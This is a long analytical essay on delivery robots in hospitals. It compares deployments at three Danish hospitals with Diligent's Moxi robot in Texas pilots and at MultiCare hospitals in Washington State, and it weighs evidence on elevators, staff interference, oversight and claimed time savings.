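Suppose that a robot needs *g* undisturbed minutes to call an elevator and get in, and that it starts again whenever a person turns up. If people arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* per minute, the average time until the robot is on board is

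(*e*^(*λg*) − 1) / *λ* minutes.

With *g* at one minute, the robot takes about three minutes when two people arrive per minute, more than 13 minutes when four do, and over an hour when six do. These figures are only illustrative, because real arrivals come in bunches and some people would wave the robot through. But they show why a rule that works at night can fail at lunchtime, when the robots have meals to deliver. Whoever programmed the override in Trondheim may well have been trying to prevent this.

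The robot and a polite person can also deadlock, each waiting for the other to enter. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) suggests that the robot could propose that the person go first. This clears the doorway, but the robot still has to get upstairs.

### What people accept at the elevator door

In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) measured how often people would let a robot go first. They showed 335 online participants videos of a humanoid delivery robot at an elevator too small to share, and asked them to imagine being in a hurry and carrying heavy shopping. Participants who let the robot go first had to sit through a 30-second wait. The researchers told some participants that the robot would give priority to humans and others that it would not always do so. In a second round, the robot either asked, "Would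 you please let me go first?" or ordered, "Let me go first!"

When the robot made no request, about a third of participants let it go first. When it asked politely, 68% let it go first in the group that expected it to wait and then saw it wait, and 83% did in the group that expected an assertive robot and then saw it go first. Babel and colleagues stress the importance of expectations, but the difference between these two groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). Asking seems to have caused most of the increase. Participants liked the robot less when it gave orders or went in first.

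These shares can go into the formula for the robot that always yields, if people who let it pass don't delay it. With four people arriving a minute, the robot's average wait falls from 13 minutes to about five if a third of them give way unasked, and to about two if 68% give way when asked. People may be more generous behind a screen than in a lobby, but even a much lower rate would shorten the wait. A robot that asks to go first may therefore not need the power to override anyone.

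Research with a physical robot also provides evidence against letting robots jump the queue. In *Hey, Robot! Don’t Cut in Line* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 30 people with an average age of about 27 stood at a real elevator with a delivery robot that a researcher steered by remote control. The robot yielded, cut in line or took its turn. The same people also played office customers following a delivery on a screen. In both roles, they rated yielding and taking turns as more acceptable than cutting in, although cutting in was the quickest. The customers' agreement is striking, but they had also played the bystander, and none of them was waiting for urgent medicine, such as an antibiotic.

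People don't necessarily want robots to copy human manners, though. *Exploring machine-like behaviors for socially acceptable robot navigation in elevators* (Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez et al., 2022) reports an online study in which participants held robots to different standards from humans on priority and personal distance, and preferred machine-like behaviour. NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* summarises later tests of two signals, both of which most participants understood. They saw a slow move backwards with pulsing blue lights as polite, and a move forwards with an alert sound as faster but aggressive, and justified only in urgent cases. The robot's unintended movements confused people, who sometimes thought a safety pause meant it was giving way and reclaimed their turn.

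The best argument for having hospital robots ask for priority is that they then need to perceive less. A nurse with a patient can say no, or just get in, and the robot needn't know why. This works less well for people who find it hard to refuse. Babel and colleagues worry that older people and those who can't stand for long might give way to a robot when they need the elevator more. Staff who meet the robots every day may also get tired of the question, as Colombino and colleagues warn about spoken announcements in offices. A robot carrying towels could wait its turn silently, while one carrying an urgent sample could ask to go first, provided that whoever loaded each robot had entered its contents.

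## Kitchen staff, porters and laboratory technicians in Danish hospitals

The two delivery robots at the hospital in Sønderborg, Denmark, didn't fit into an elevator when they had a cart attached, so they never competed with patients for one. They worked only in the basement, where they shared narrow corridors with porters driving trucks. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them.

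Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, studied the hospital in May 2020, four years after it installed the robots. They interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them kitchen staff, observed the robots at work, and took tours in which kitchen staff explained their tasks. Kristina Tornbjerg, who later published as Eriksen, went on to study robots at hospitals in Aabenraa and Odense. The laboratory technicians in Odense worked well with theirs. The three hospitals are easier to compare because she studied them all in much the same way, but she also analysed nearly all the material alone, which she lists as a weakness in her dissertation.

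### Seven steps or twenty-eight

The Sønderborg robots were autonomous mobile robots from the Danish company MiR, which had developed them for industry. Each robot found a cart by its QR code, hooked onto it and pulled it to another spot in the basement. The robots were meant to spare kitchen staff from hauling heavy carts of dishes and cutlery, but staff still had to bring each cart down from the kitchen, park it where a robot could find it and collect it at the other end. Staff named the robots Prop and Berta, after a man and his cow in a Danish children's story. The kitchen manager told Tornbjerg Eriksen that names made people milder towards the robots, and that she warned rude porters Berta could get upset.

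The kitchen depended on the robots because they were the only extra resource it had received for its new meal service. Its deputy manager described a robot's errand in seven steps, from sending the robot off to getting the cart back. Tornbjerg, Kanstrup and colleagues (2021) followed one errand and counted 28 steps in *Investigating human-robot cooperation in a hospital environment*.

Most of the extra steps came from the robot meeting people. A porter drove too close, and the robot stopped. A health worker then stepped out in front of it, and it stopped again, flashed its lights and repeated "Please step back!" A kitchen worker arrived with a cart of hot meals and couldn't get past. Both women had to wait about five minutes until the robot was ready to move, so this one stop took up nearly ten minutes of staff time. Later in the errand, another porter had to drive slowly behind the robot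 in a truck.

It was natural, not careless, for managers planning an errand to think of the cart and the destination and leave these encounters out. The robot did eventually complete all seven steps, but the seven-step version includes nobody else, so the managers couldn't tell from it whom the errand would hold up.

### Lanes and safety stops

The hospital had divided the basement corridors into a lane for pedestrians and cyclists and a lane for heavy traffic, such as the porters' trucks, but nobody had assigned the robots to either. The hospital and the robots' developers marked robot lanes at the junctions, and staff expected the robots to stay in them. The robots left the lanes to avoid people, trucks and things lying on the floor, and often drove down the middle of the corridor.

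The missing lane assignment was a specification gap, though filling it might not have helped much. A robot would have stopped constantly for people in the pedestrian lane and held up the trucks in the heavy lane. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup don't describe any rule in the robots' software for following the painted lanes. If there was none, the paint only misled people about where the robots would go. If there was one, avoiding obstacles evidently outweighed it.

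The safety stop caused more trouble. The robot stopped at once when its sensors detected a person or object too close. This rule is sensible in a factory, where people near the robots have training and the floor is kept clear, but in a corridor full of patients, cyclists, porters and workmen, somebody was too close much of the time. Staff didn't realise that the robots stopped to avoid hurting anyone, or that a box left on the floor could strand one. A robot that couldn't get around an obstacle waited until the way was clear, sometimes while its battery ran down.

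The long waits were mostly due to a gap in the instructions, because the rule covered stopping but not what to do if nothing changed. An instruction to call for help would have got the robot past the box, but it would not have helped a porter stuck behind a robot that kept stopping and starting all the way down the corridor.

### Why kitchen staff did the robots' work

Eight of the 16 kitchen workers did the robots' tasks themselves. "If I want something to be done, I will need to do it myself," one said. Six of the eight also complained that the robots slowed their work. Five of the 16 walked with the robots in case something went wrong. Escorting a slow robot takes at least as long as pushing the cart, so these trips can't have saved any time.

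The robots may still have reduced the physical strain on staff, even on escorted trips, which was part of the reason the hospital bought them. A younger kitchen worker told Tornbjerg Eriksen that most of the morning shift were older and used the robots a lot because the carts were heavy. Younger staff tended to fetch the carts themselves. The kitchen leader thought the staff couldn't have managed without the robots.

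Those who gave up on the robots had no good way to find out what was wrong. A tablet showed where each robot was, as long as it stayed in range, but not what it was doing. A stationary robot might have stopped for a person or a box, lost its network connection or run out of power, or a porter might have switched it off. The right response depends on the cause, since anyone can move a box, but the supplier has to deal with a software error, and managers have to talk to each other about sabotage. Kitchen staff had to go and look, and even then they often couldn't tell a breakdown from interference. If the supplier didn't answer the phone, they left the robots until the next day.

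The kitchen workers needed the cart, and after four years they had good reason to doubt that it would come. The cause hardly mattered to them, so when they called the robots unreliable, they were counting the porters' interference as well as the robots' own errors. Nobody can now say how much of the unreliability was due to each. A hospital that responded by buying better robots might have found that they stopped almost as often.

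### Why porters interfered

The robots saved the porters no work. Porters drove fast and often couldn't overtake a robot in the narrow corridors. "I have to slow down and drive behind it," one complained to Tornbjerg Eriksen. In the American hospitals, nurses who left a patient to unload a robot at least received the medicines, but the Sønderborg porters lost time to save another department effort, and no account of the case mentions anything they got in return.

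A kitchen worker suggested that the porters had another motive. They used to move the food trolleys, she said, and saw the robots as a threat to their work. This is plausible, but she worked in the department that had taken over the job. The porters' own recorded complaints are about delay, noise and blocked corridors, though they may not have wanted to admit to a researcher that they feared for their jobs. The delays are still the better documented motive.

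The reports of sabotage also call for some caution. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup report that it was "not uncommon" for frustrated workers to switch robots off, lock them up or pour food into them. Tornbjerg Eriksen adds kicking and urination, and explains that she heard these "war stories" from kitchen staff, who were angry with the porters and had an interest in blaming them. The six porters she interviewed openly disliked the robots, so some interference probably took place, but it is unknown how often it happened or how many porters took part.

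Her dissertation borrows a distinction between non-use, misuse and sabotage. The eight kitchen workers who did without the robots are an example of non-use. Switching off a robot that blocks the way is misuse, because it keeps the robot from its task but doesn't damage it. Pouring food into one is sabotage. A porter who switches off a robot may only want to get past, so a better passing rule could be enough. It probably wouldn't satisfy a porter who pours food into a robot, since that porter presumably wants it gone.

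A robot that a porter had disabled or boxed in might be left in the middle of the corridor, where it held up the next porter. One kitchen worker said that people who interfered with the robots forgot they were hindering themselves. But the porter who got past a robot may well not have been the one it later delayed, which would help explain why the habit persisted.

### Blood samples in Odense

*Understanding human-robot teamwork in the wild* (Eriksen and Bodenhagen, 2023) describes a much happier arrangement at Odense University Hospital, based on fieldwork in late November 2022. Two robots carried blood samples from a clinic and a children's ward on the first floor to the laboratory on the ground floor. Esben Hansen, the hospital's technical manager, had built them from MiR bases and spare parts, including a cabinet he found in a basement. The larger robot, Hubot, had been running for four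 years and saved staff a daily walk of about eight kilometres. Hubot2 had been there for three weeks.

The laboratory technicians in Odense found the robots easy to use and described them as something between a tool and a colleague, much as staff did in Ljungblad's Swedish study. One technician decorated Hubot for Christmas. Porters used to carry the samples, so the technicians did not have to give up a task or learn to share one. They loaded a robot when they were ready and sent it off with a few taps on a phone. The robots stood in the corridor for an average of 20 minutes before anyone loaded them, and nobody minded because there was plenty of room. In Sønderborg, by contrast, people often had to wait for the robots.

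Hansen insisted that the robots must not irritate anyone, since one bad experience could turn staff against them. A robot with a problem texted and emailed him and two colleagues, and he aimed to start fixing it within five minutes. He could usually do this from his phone, and had done so from Italy. He also trained the staff, who knew to call him. Eriksen and Bodenhagen attribute the success mainly to Hansen's clear responsibility for the robots and to a building that suited them.

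One employee told Tornbjerg Eriksen in confidence that the robots kept stopping and had stood face to face asking each other to step aside. The employee didn't dare tell Hansen because he was so fond of the robots. Hansen had introduced the researcher to the staff, and some thought she was one of his technical staff, so others may have kept similar complaints to themselves.

The robots also needed more help than their users seem to have noticed. When Hubot arrived at an empty ward, a cleaner went to find someone to unload it. She remarked that one always had to keep an eye on him. On another occasion, two technicians struggled with Hubot2's lock, entered its destination and went back to their patients, but they hadn't pressed the screen hard enough and the robot didn't move. Sick children were waiting, and after a couple of minutes the researcher sent it off herself, so at least one of the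 successful deliveries she observed depended on her being there.

A woman who delivered the hospital's mail used to park her scooter by the wall, and more than once she came back to find it on the floor with letters scattered around it. Witnesses told her that Hubot2 had knocked it over and driven on. She complained at the children's ward, where the robot started its trips, but it kept happening. Hansen knew that the robots couldn't detect low objects, but not that this was causing trouble. When the researcher told him, he promptly reprogrammed the robot's zones to keep it away from the wall at that spot.

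Hansen's five-minute rule worked for problems that the robot could report. A robot stuck in an elevator sent him a message, but one that knocked over a scooter and continued to the laboratory registered the trip as a normal delivery. Hansen also hadn't trained the mail carrier, who evidently didn't know whom to call. Like the Sønderborg porters, she got extra work from the robot and no benefit. Her problem was solved because a researcher happened to be walking behind the robot.

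### Eight robots in Aabenraa

The hospital in Aabenraa, which belongs to the same organisation as the one in Sønderborg, had eight of Aethon's TUG robots. They carried dishes and cutlery between the basement, the kitchen and the wards. The evidence from Aabenraa is limited because Tornbjerg Eriksen visited in July 2020, when many staff were on holiday and building work had stopped most of the robots from running. She relied mainly on 15 interviews, only two of them with porters.

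The robots' software allowed only one robot at a time into certain zones, such as the cramped kitchen, so the others queued outside. Staff saw several robots standing idle, assumed they had broken down and called the technician. He often did nothing, because the queue cleared by itself within ten minutes. "They just need a chance," he said. The instruction was reasonable, but nobody had explained it to the people who met the robots in the corridor.

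Porters commonly pressed the robots' emergency stop buttons here too, in this case to avoid waiting for an elevator. When robots were late, dirty dishes piled up, and one kitchen worker on the evening shift could end up with a whole day's washing. A porter who saved minutes at the elevator could therefore create extra work for someone in the kitchen, who had no way of knowing why the dishes were late.

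| | Sønderborg | Aabenraa | Odense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Two robots pulling kitchen carts | Eight robots carrying kitchen carts | Two robots carrying blood samples |
| Building | Narrow basement shared with trucks | Kitchen, wards and shared elevators, with some open space | Wide corridors and one shared elevator |
| Responsibility | Nobody in particular | A technician with other duties | The technical manager who built them |
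| When a robot stopped | Staff went to look for it and might call the supplier | Staff called the technician, who could call Aethon | The robot alerted the manager, who aimed to respond within five minutes |
| Porters | Some interfered with the robots | Some pressed the emergency stop | The researcher interviewed none |

### Expectations, corridors or interests

Tornbjerg and Kanstrup attribute much of the trouble in Sønderborg to unrealistic expectations. Managers and staff thought the robots would fit in by themselves, and became frustrated when they didn't. These expectations explain the frustration better than they explain the delays, because a porter who understands why a robot has stopped still has to wait behind it. By 2020 the kitchen staff's expectations were quite low, and half of them had stopped relying on the robots. Better information would probably have helped more in Aabenraa,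 where people kept reporting robots that were only queuing.

The evidence that the building mattered is stronger, and some of it comes from Odense. Hansen had tried running robots in his own hospital's basement, which had narrow corridors and fast trucks like the basement in Sønderborg, and he decided against it. He told Tornbjerg Eriksen that the robots could drive there but would only cause problems. If a robot steers around an obstacle in a narrow corridor and meets someone coming the other way, it stops and blocks the corridor. A more capable robot could therefore be worse than a simple one that waits behind the obstacle. This suggests that even an attentive manager with a five-minute rule couldn't have made the robots work well in the Sønderborg basement, although it rests on Hansen's own account.

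How much the robots got in the way also depended on their task. Prop and Berta pulled carts and needed room to swing them around corners, whereas the Odense robots carried everything in a cabinet on top. A Sønderborg robot with a cabinet might have got in the way much less, but it couldn't have moved the kitchen's carts.

The effect of clear responsibility is harder to isolate. Aabenraa had a technician whom everyone could call, and porters there still stopped the robots. But he had other work and seems to have had nothing like Hansen's automatic alerts, so the case shows at most that appointing someone isn't enough.

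Robots in Odense also took over a task from porters, who used to carry the blood samples, yet Tornbjerg Eriksen reports no sabotage there. She thinks the porters were content because they had plenty of other work. If she is right, losing a task doesn't by itself turn porters against robots, and the daily obstruction in Sønderborg probably provoked porters there more than the lost work did. But she interviewed no porters in Odense, and the Sønderborg porters might have valued the trolley work more than the Odense porters valued carrying samples.

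Better instructions could have removed some of that obstruction. The hospital could have kept the robots out of the basement at the porters' busiest times, or had them pull into a side room when a truck came up behind. But either rule would have delayed the kitchen's carts, which the kitchen needed back in time to wash and refill. In a corridor too narrow for both robots and trucks, a rule can shift the waiting from porters to kitchen staff but can't remove it. Somebody had to decide whose time mattered more, and the robots' settings in effect favoured the kitchen, perhaps without anyone noticing that there was a decision to make. So the conflict was partly a specification gap and partly a clash of interests. To address the clash, the hospital would have had to offer the porters something, such as a robot to take over one of their own heavy jobs.

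These findings are uncertain. The three hospitals had 12 robots between them and differed in task, building, staffing and equipment all at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributed. The researcher mostly interviewed people she met or others recommended. Eriksen and Bodenhagen chose Odense because of its unusual focus on robots, and it served as a test site for a large robot company. Few hospitals have a technical manager who builds the robots himself.

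Sønderborg ran no pilot before it installed its robots. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup think a pilot might have revealed the problems in time to make changes. This seems right, since a few days in the corridor would have been enough to see trucks queuing behind a stopped robot. But the hospital would also have had to survey the porters. If it had asked only the kitchen staff, the robots' intended users, it could have learned that their backs hurt less and missed how the robots affected the porters.

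## Moxi in American hospitals

Diligent Robotics ran pilots, unlike the hospital in Sønderborg, and staff on the pilot wards generally liked having Moxi around. Nurses in Washington State later had so much trouble with Moxi that those who spoke to reporters had almost stopped using it, and two of their hospitals got rid of it. Neither account comes from a neutral party, since the company took part in the study of the pilots and a nurses' union publicised the trouble in Washington.

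### Three pilots in Texas

*Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice* (Tietze and McBride, 2020) describes trials of about a month at three Texas hospitals. The American Nurses Association carried out the study with Diligent and published it. All three hospitals were known for innovation and were fairly close to Diligent's office in Austin, so Moxi had a favourable start. The first trial was in Dallas, where neurology staff met Moxi in September 2018 and it began working round the clock in October, according to HFM Magazine's *Nurses recruit robot helper*.

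| Hospital | Ward | Some of Moxi's tasks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Health Presbyterian, Dallas | Neurology, 21 beds | Bringing water before medication times; taking samples to the laboratory at night and on weekends | About five minutes saved per nurse per patient |
| University of Texas Medical Branch, Galveston | Medical-surgical, 16 beds | Hanging clean linen on patients' doors; restocking the supply room | No separate findings |
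| Houston Methodist | Medical-surgical, 20 beds | Bringing slippers and wristbands for patients at risk of falling; checking the warning signs outside their rooms | All signs matched patients' records within 30 to 45 minutes of a change |

In Houston, Moxi checked the fall-risk signs outside patients' rooms, an unusual job for a delivery robot. Every half hour, Diligent received a list of each patient's current risk of falling. If the risk had changed, Moxi drove to the room, scanned the sign and compared it with the list. The job suited a robot because the correct risk level was already in the patient's record. A nurse who updates a record and then has to run to someone else can easily forget to change the sign.

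Other tasks took more preparation. Staff put hooks on doors and placed drawers or boxes outside rooms so that Moxi had somewhere to leave things. The robot had no direct connection to patients' electronic records, so in Dallas the charge nurses, who run a ward during a shift, designed two forms listing what each patient would need. They filled these in every shift, in effect rewriting part of Moxi's specification, and Diligent's engineers programmed the robot accordingly. Few hospitals could expect a supplier to provide that much help after a pilot.

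Moxi's instructions still had gaps. Linen costs fell at one hospital and rose at another, which Tietze and McBride trace to where Moxi left the linen. Unused sheets left outside a room could go to another patient, but those left inside became an expense. Moxi had put the sheets where it was told to, but nobody had considered what would happen to the unused ones. A staff comment suggests another explanation, that the ward had been skipping linen changes before Moxi came. If so, the extra cost may partly reflect better care.

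The researchers collected 119 comments from staff and sorted them into 33 categories, about half of them positive. Staff walked less, and they liked having water at every bedside, which made it easier to give medicines. But the day shift was too chaotic for Moxi to get around, and one person recalled waiting until 11 a.m. for anything to happen. Some patients suspected that the robot's eyes were recording them.

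The published percentages are shares of the 33 categories, not of comments or people, so they can't show how many nurses were satisfied. "We missed Moxi" is even classed as neutral or negative. Becker's Hospital Review's *Illinois health system rolls out robotic nursing assistant* nevertheless reports that a majority of nurses said the robot saved them energy and gave them more time with patients going home. Tietze and McBride do write that most nurses used their extra time to teach patients and prepare them for discharge, but they give no count.

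The study also has little information about what went wrong. In its summary of the three sites, the entry for barriers is "not applicable" for Dallas and "not provided" for the other two. Galveston gave staff a questionnaire on how usable the robot was, but the study doesn't include the results. Tietze and McBride explicitly exclude failure management, storage and cleaning from their scope. A hospital could learn a lot from the study about which tasks Moxi is useful for before ordering one, but almost nothing about how to handle problems such as the robot getting stuck on the wrong floor.

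Other early evidence is also favourable but thin. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026) mentions another pilot in which Moxi delivered medicines four times faster than before, but the earlier figure came from staff anecdotes rather than measurements.

### From Spokane to Tacoma

MultiCare, a system of 13 hospitals in Washington State, started with four Moxis at Deaconess Hospital in Spokane in January 2023. It wanted the robots to run errands that took up 45 to 75 minutes of a shift, according to Elevator World's *Hospital Robots Launched in Washington State* (2023). Becker's Hospital Review's *MultiCare rolls out nursing aid robots to 2 hospitals* reports that Tacoma General and Mary Bridge Children's Hospital followed in May. Good Samaritan Hospital in Puyallup received robots that summer.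 Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, the most detailed account of the deployment, reports a peak of 14 robots in five hospitals.

MultiCare's executives were enthusiastic about Moxi at first. *More Than a Helper*, by Busick and Jackson, credits the robots with 9,955 deliveries and 4.92 million saved steps in three and a half months. It says that visitors posed for selfies with Moxi and that nurses kept thinking of new uses, such as moving heart monitors. The robots evidently worked at least some of the time. *The Hospital Robots among Us* (Nusbaum, 2023) describes one leaving an elevator in a busy Tacoma hospital and using its arm to open a door with a badge while patients and visitors watched.

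Good Samaritan stopped using Moxi in July 2024 and Tacoma General in August 2025, according to Proof News. Tacoma General's managers told staff in an email that "utilization of the robots was not extensive." MultiCare's spokesperson, Scott Thompson, said the cost didn't match the usage, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*.

Accounts disagree on when the programme ended. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* gives the date as early 2025. In *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot*, a mock obituary in the Washington State Nurses Association newsletter, Nodell (2026) writes that the robot's use ended in 2025 after less than two years. That length of use fits Good Samaritan, but Moxi would have been at Tacoma General for about 27 months. Proof News quotes the managers' email from August 2025, so its date for Tacoma General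 is probably the best one. None of these accounts gives an end date for Deaconess.

### Elevators, escorts and blood samples

Many of the nurses' complaints involved elevators. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan, told Proof News that Moxi called for help when it had to press elevator buttons and went back and forth between the doors, unable to tell which elevator to take. It also got lost in corridors. If something blocked its charging spot, it spun in circles.

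Andrea Thomaz, who co-founded Diligent and runs it, replied that MultiCare was an important early partner that had helped the company "refine elevator integration", which comes fairly close to conceding the point. Diligent also announced in 2024 that its robots had ridden elevators on their own more than 100,000 times. That figure shows that Moxi could use elevators, but not how often it failed or whether most of the rides were in a few easy buildings. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics, told Proof News that many hospitals are patchworks of linked buildings where robots have a harder time.

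*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) notes that Moxi doesn't understand instructions in ordinary language. A nurse who found the robot at the wrong elevator couldn't tell it to take the other one, the way they could tell a new porter.

The elevator trouble led to the second complaint, that Moxi needed an escort. Lapkin said it became a running joke to have a robot "if we have a human with her all the time". Nodell also reports that the robots needed an escort between floors. It isn't clear who the escorts were, but Thomaz said that Diligent kept engineers at MultiCare's hospitals for a long time, so some of the escorts may have been the company's own staff. If so, the nurses lost little time, but the hospital still wouldn't have known how well the robot would work once the engineers left.

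Good Samaritan's nurses also stopped trusting Moxi with blood samples. Lapkin and her colleagues, whose patients were critically ill, worried that the robot would get lost on the way to the laboratory. A sample that arrives too late is useless, and the nurse has to draw blood from the patient again.

The nurses could have believed that the robot usually worked and still chosen to carry samples themselves. Suppose the robot saves a nurse a ten-minute walk, but she loses half an hour if it spoils the sample. If only her time matters, she should use the robot as long as it spoils fewer than one sample in three. But if she considers the delay to a very sick patient as bad as losing another ten hours of her own time, she should carry the sample herself once the robot spoils more than about one in 60. So a robot that delivers 95% of its samples on time could still be a bad choice for an intensive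 care unit.

In Odense, laboratory technicians were happy to send samples by robot, but their robots followed a short, regular route and a manager responded to problems within minutes. It is unclear from Lapkin's account how often Moxi delivered samples late. Once the nurses stopped sending samples, nobody could find out, and there were no further deliveries that might have restored their trust.

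The most alarming story comes from an anonymous nurse at Tacoma General, who said a colleague was in an elevator when Moxi got in after her and wedged her into a corner. The colleague couldn't get out until the robot reached its floor, and then she had to ride back down. The account is second-hand, and neither Diligent's statement nor MultiCare's addresses it. It is plausible, though, because the robot weighs about 300 pounds and is harder to turn in a smaller space. HelpMate's rule of taking only an empty elevator would have prevented the incident. Moxi may have been following a different rule or failed to detect her.

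### Pneumatic tubes and candy

Both hospitals already had pneumatic tubes, which push small containers through pipes with air pressure. "We already have a way to ferry something back and forth," Lapkin said. Thomaz answered that tubes carry small, urgent items between fixed points, whereas Moxi handles bulkier loads and can make several stops. That is a good reply for bed linen or a bag of supplies, but a weaker one for the blood samples and medicines that Busick and Jackson listed among Moxi's deliveries. Those are often small and urgent, so without Moxi, staff could have sent many of them by tube instead of carrying them.

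Nurses dressed the robot in a wig and considered putting it in a union T-shirt. One Good Samaritan nurse told Proof News that they used Moxi to send candy to other floors more than for anything else. Some of this was probably mockery, but the candy deliveries suggest that Moxi could at least sometimes find its way to another floor, perhaps with an escort, and that "always lost" would be an exaggeration. The nurses had kept Moxi for a load where its unreliability hardly mattered, since candy doesn't spoil if it arrives an hour late.

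The evidence for all these complaints comes from a few people. Proof News names two nurses, both from Good Samaritan, and quotes others anonymously because they feared retaliation or lacked permission to speak. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* repeats the complaints in Nodell almost word for word, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. Nodell, the union's communications manager, was writing a joke with a serious purpose.

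Still, people with opposing interests agree on the main points. Both the nurses and the managers who had chosen the robots said the robots were barely used. The nurses said the robots struggled with elevators, and Thomaz said Diligent improved how the robots handled them with MultiCare's help. The story about the trapped nurse has no similar support from both sides.

### What the nurses had asked for

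Ruth Gelbach, another Good Samaritan nurse, objected to how the robots arrived. The nurses were negotiating a contract at the time and had asked for "break nurses" to cover for colleagues during breaks, but they got Moxi instead. Gelbach took this to mean that "the robots were worth spending money on; the nurses weren't". MultiCare's spokesperson replied that Moxi was there to support nurses.

Serve Robotics expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year in revenue from each hospital. If MultiCare paid a similar amount, each hospital's fee might have covered one to three full-time nurses. Filling a single post around the clock takes more than four people, so cancelling the robots would not have solved the staffing problem. But it could have paid for some of the break nurses, and the staff would have known how to work with them. The American Hospital Association's *Collaborative Robot Aims to Ease Stress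 on Nurses* relays a suggestion that hospital leaders compare the two investments before they buy.

MultiCare could fairly claim to have listened to nurses. Busick and Jackson describe 52 sessions with 1,000 nurses, who said they spent too much time on chores such as hunting for supplies. According to the Tacoma News Tribune's *Tacoma General's newest employee works 22 hours a day and says little*, the union's director, David Keepnews, said the union did not oppose Moxi in principle but was concerned that MultiCare was introducing technology "without involving nurses". Both claims can be true, because a manager can ask nurses what wastes their time without asking whether they want a robot, a question that might have brought up the pneumatic tubes.

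Even nurses who want the robot have reason to ask what will happen to the time it saves. Richard Booth, a nursing researcher whom Tietze and McBride interviewed for the Texas study, warned that hospitals might use that time to give each nurse more patients. The robot could then work perfectly and still leave nurses as busy as before. Tietze and McBride want hospital leaders to protect the time saved. Nurses at Good Samaritan, where Lapkin said managers had left beds unfilled because they lacked staff, may well have wondered whether they would be given more patients.

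ChristianaCare, a hospital system in Delaware, planned to give nurses a larger role. More than 100 nurses would help decide which tasks to give its six Moxis, and more than 400 nurses on 11 units would work with the robots and give feedback. ChristianaCare also planned to connect Moxi to patients' records so that the robot could detect when a nurse needed something. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* lists ChristianaCare among Moxi's users in 2026. Its continued use of the robots fits the idea that consulting nurses helps, but its hospitals may also have better elevators, and the numbers of nurses come from a plan, not from a report of what happened.

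If nurses do have a say, it should probably be first in whether to have a robot at all, and then in what to tell it to do. The Texas charge nurses had plenty of influence over what the robot was told to do, but this required somebody to fill in their forms every shift.

### Reddit posts and hospitals that kept Moxi

Stephanie Tulk Jesso, an engineer at Binghamton University, searched Reddit posts about Moxi for the opinions of nurses beyond these hospitals. She found 19 users who claimed direct experience with the robot, and told Proof News that all 19 were negative about it. She concluded that Moxi "missed the mark" on reducing burnout and helping nurses do their jobs. She thinks robots in general can't yet sense and move well enough for a place as unpredictable as a hospital.

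Reddit users choose whether to post, and unhappy users are probably more likely than satisfied ones to write about a robot at work. If half of all the staff who used Moxi liked it, and unhappy users were five times as likely to post, the chance that all 19 users would be negative would be about 3%. If unhappy users were 20 times as likely to post, it would be about 40%. These figures assume that people post independently, which isn't quite true because complaints in a discussion encourage more complaints. Nobody can check whether the 19 had used the robot, or whether several of them worked at the same hospital.

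A comparison with the TUG makes the result more convincing. According to *The translation and implementation of robotics and embodied AI in healthcare*, an editorial that Tulk Jesso co-wrote, Reddit users tended to be neutral about how useful the TUG was. A general habit of complaining on Reddit would have affected opinions of both robots. Higher expectations may have hurt opinions of Moxi, since its maker presents it as a nurse's assistant, whereas the TUG is more obviously a cart. The posts are decent evidence that Moxi had more unhappy users than the TUG, but they can't show what share of Moxi's users were unhappy.

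Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi. Five confirmed that they still used it, and the other nine didn't reply. Providence's *Moxi collaborative robot has arrived* (2024) announced two Moxis for its hospital in Centralia, Washington, four months before Good Samaritan, in the same state, stopped using the robot. Two Illinois hospitals had used Moxi for more than a year when Robinson (2024) reported in *Inside Scoop* that the robots had saved them almost 9,500 hours of shift time in ten months, a figure from Diligent's own case study.

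Hospitals pay a recurring fee for Moxi, so a hospital that keeps it presumably gets some value from it. But a renewal is better evidence that managers are satisfied than that nurses are, because managers decide whether to renew, while nurses load the robot and wait for it. A disappointed hospital may also take a while to act. Tacoma General kept its robots for more than a year after Good Samaritan dropped Moxi.

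Diligent continues to operate under Serve, which, according to Proof News, bought it for $29 million in January 2026 after investors had put in more than $100 million. BD (2026), a large medical technology company, announced on December 3 that it and Diligent were exploring the use of robots in pharmacies. Thomaz told Proof News that Diligent would welcome working with MultiCare again as its next robot comes to market. The complaints from Washington all concern the earlier version and may not apply to the one Diligent began rolling out in August.

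### Why a task count can't settle the argument

Diligent reports that nearly 100 robots have completed over 1.3 million tasks. There is no particular reason to doubt the number, which shows that the robots work at least some of the time. But a completed task did not necessarily save anyone effort.

MultiCare's early figures show why. The 4.92 million steps come to about 494 for each of the 9,955 deliveries, or roughly five minutes of walking. That is a believable errand. But the total only makes sense if every delivery replaced a walk by a member of staff, and it subtracts nothing for the help that the robot needed. A fairer estimate of the time saved would be

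*N* × (*f* × *w* − *h*),

where *N* is the number of deliveries, *f* is the share that replaced a walk, *w* is the length of the walk in minutes, and *h* is the average number of minutes that staff spent helping with each delivery.

If each of the 9,955 deliveries replaced a five-minute walk and took one minute of help, the robots saved about 660 hours of staff time. If half of those same deliveries would otherwise have gone by tube or not at all, and somebody also walked with the robot for five minutes on every third trip, the robots took about 28 hours more staff time than they saved. These assumptions are invented, but the second case is plausible because the Washington nurses described escorts, tubes and unnecessary trips.

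A count of deliveries also gives a bag of candy the same weight as a set of emergency supplies. It leaves out jobs that nurses no longer trust to the robot, so the blood samples that Good Samaritan's nurses carried themselves would not have lowered Moxi's success rate. The trips are also valuable to the robot's owner whether or not they help a nurse. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told investors that buying Diligent would give Serve more data on indoor navigation, which it can use to improve its robots.

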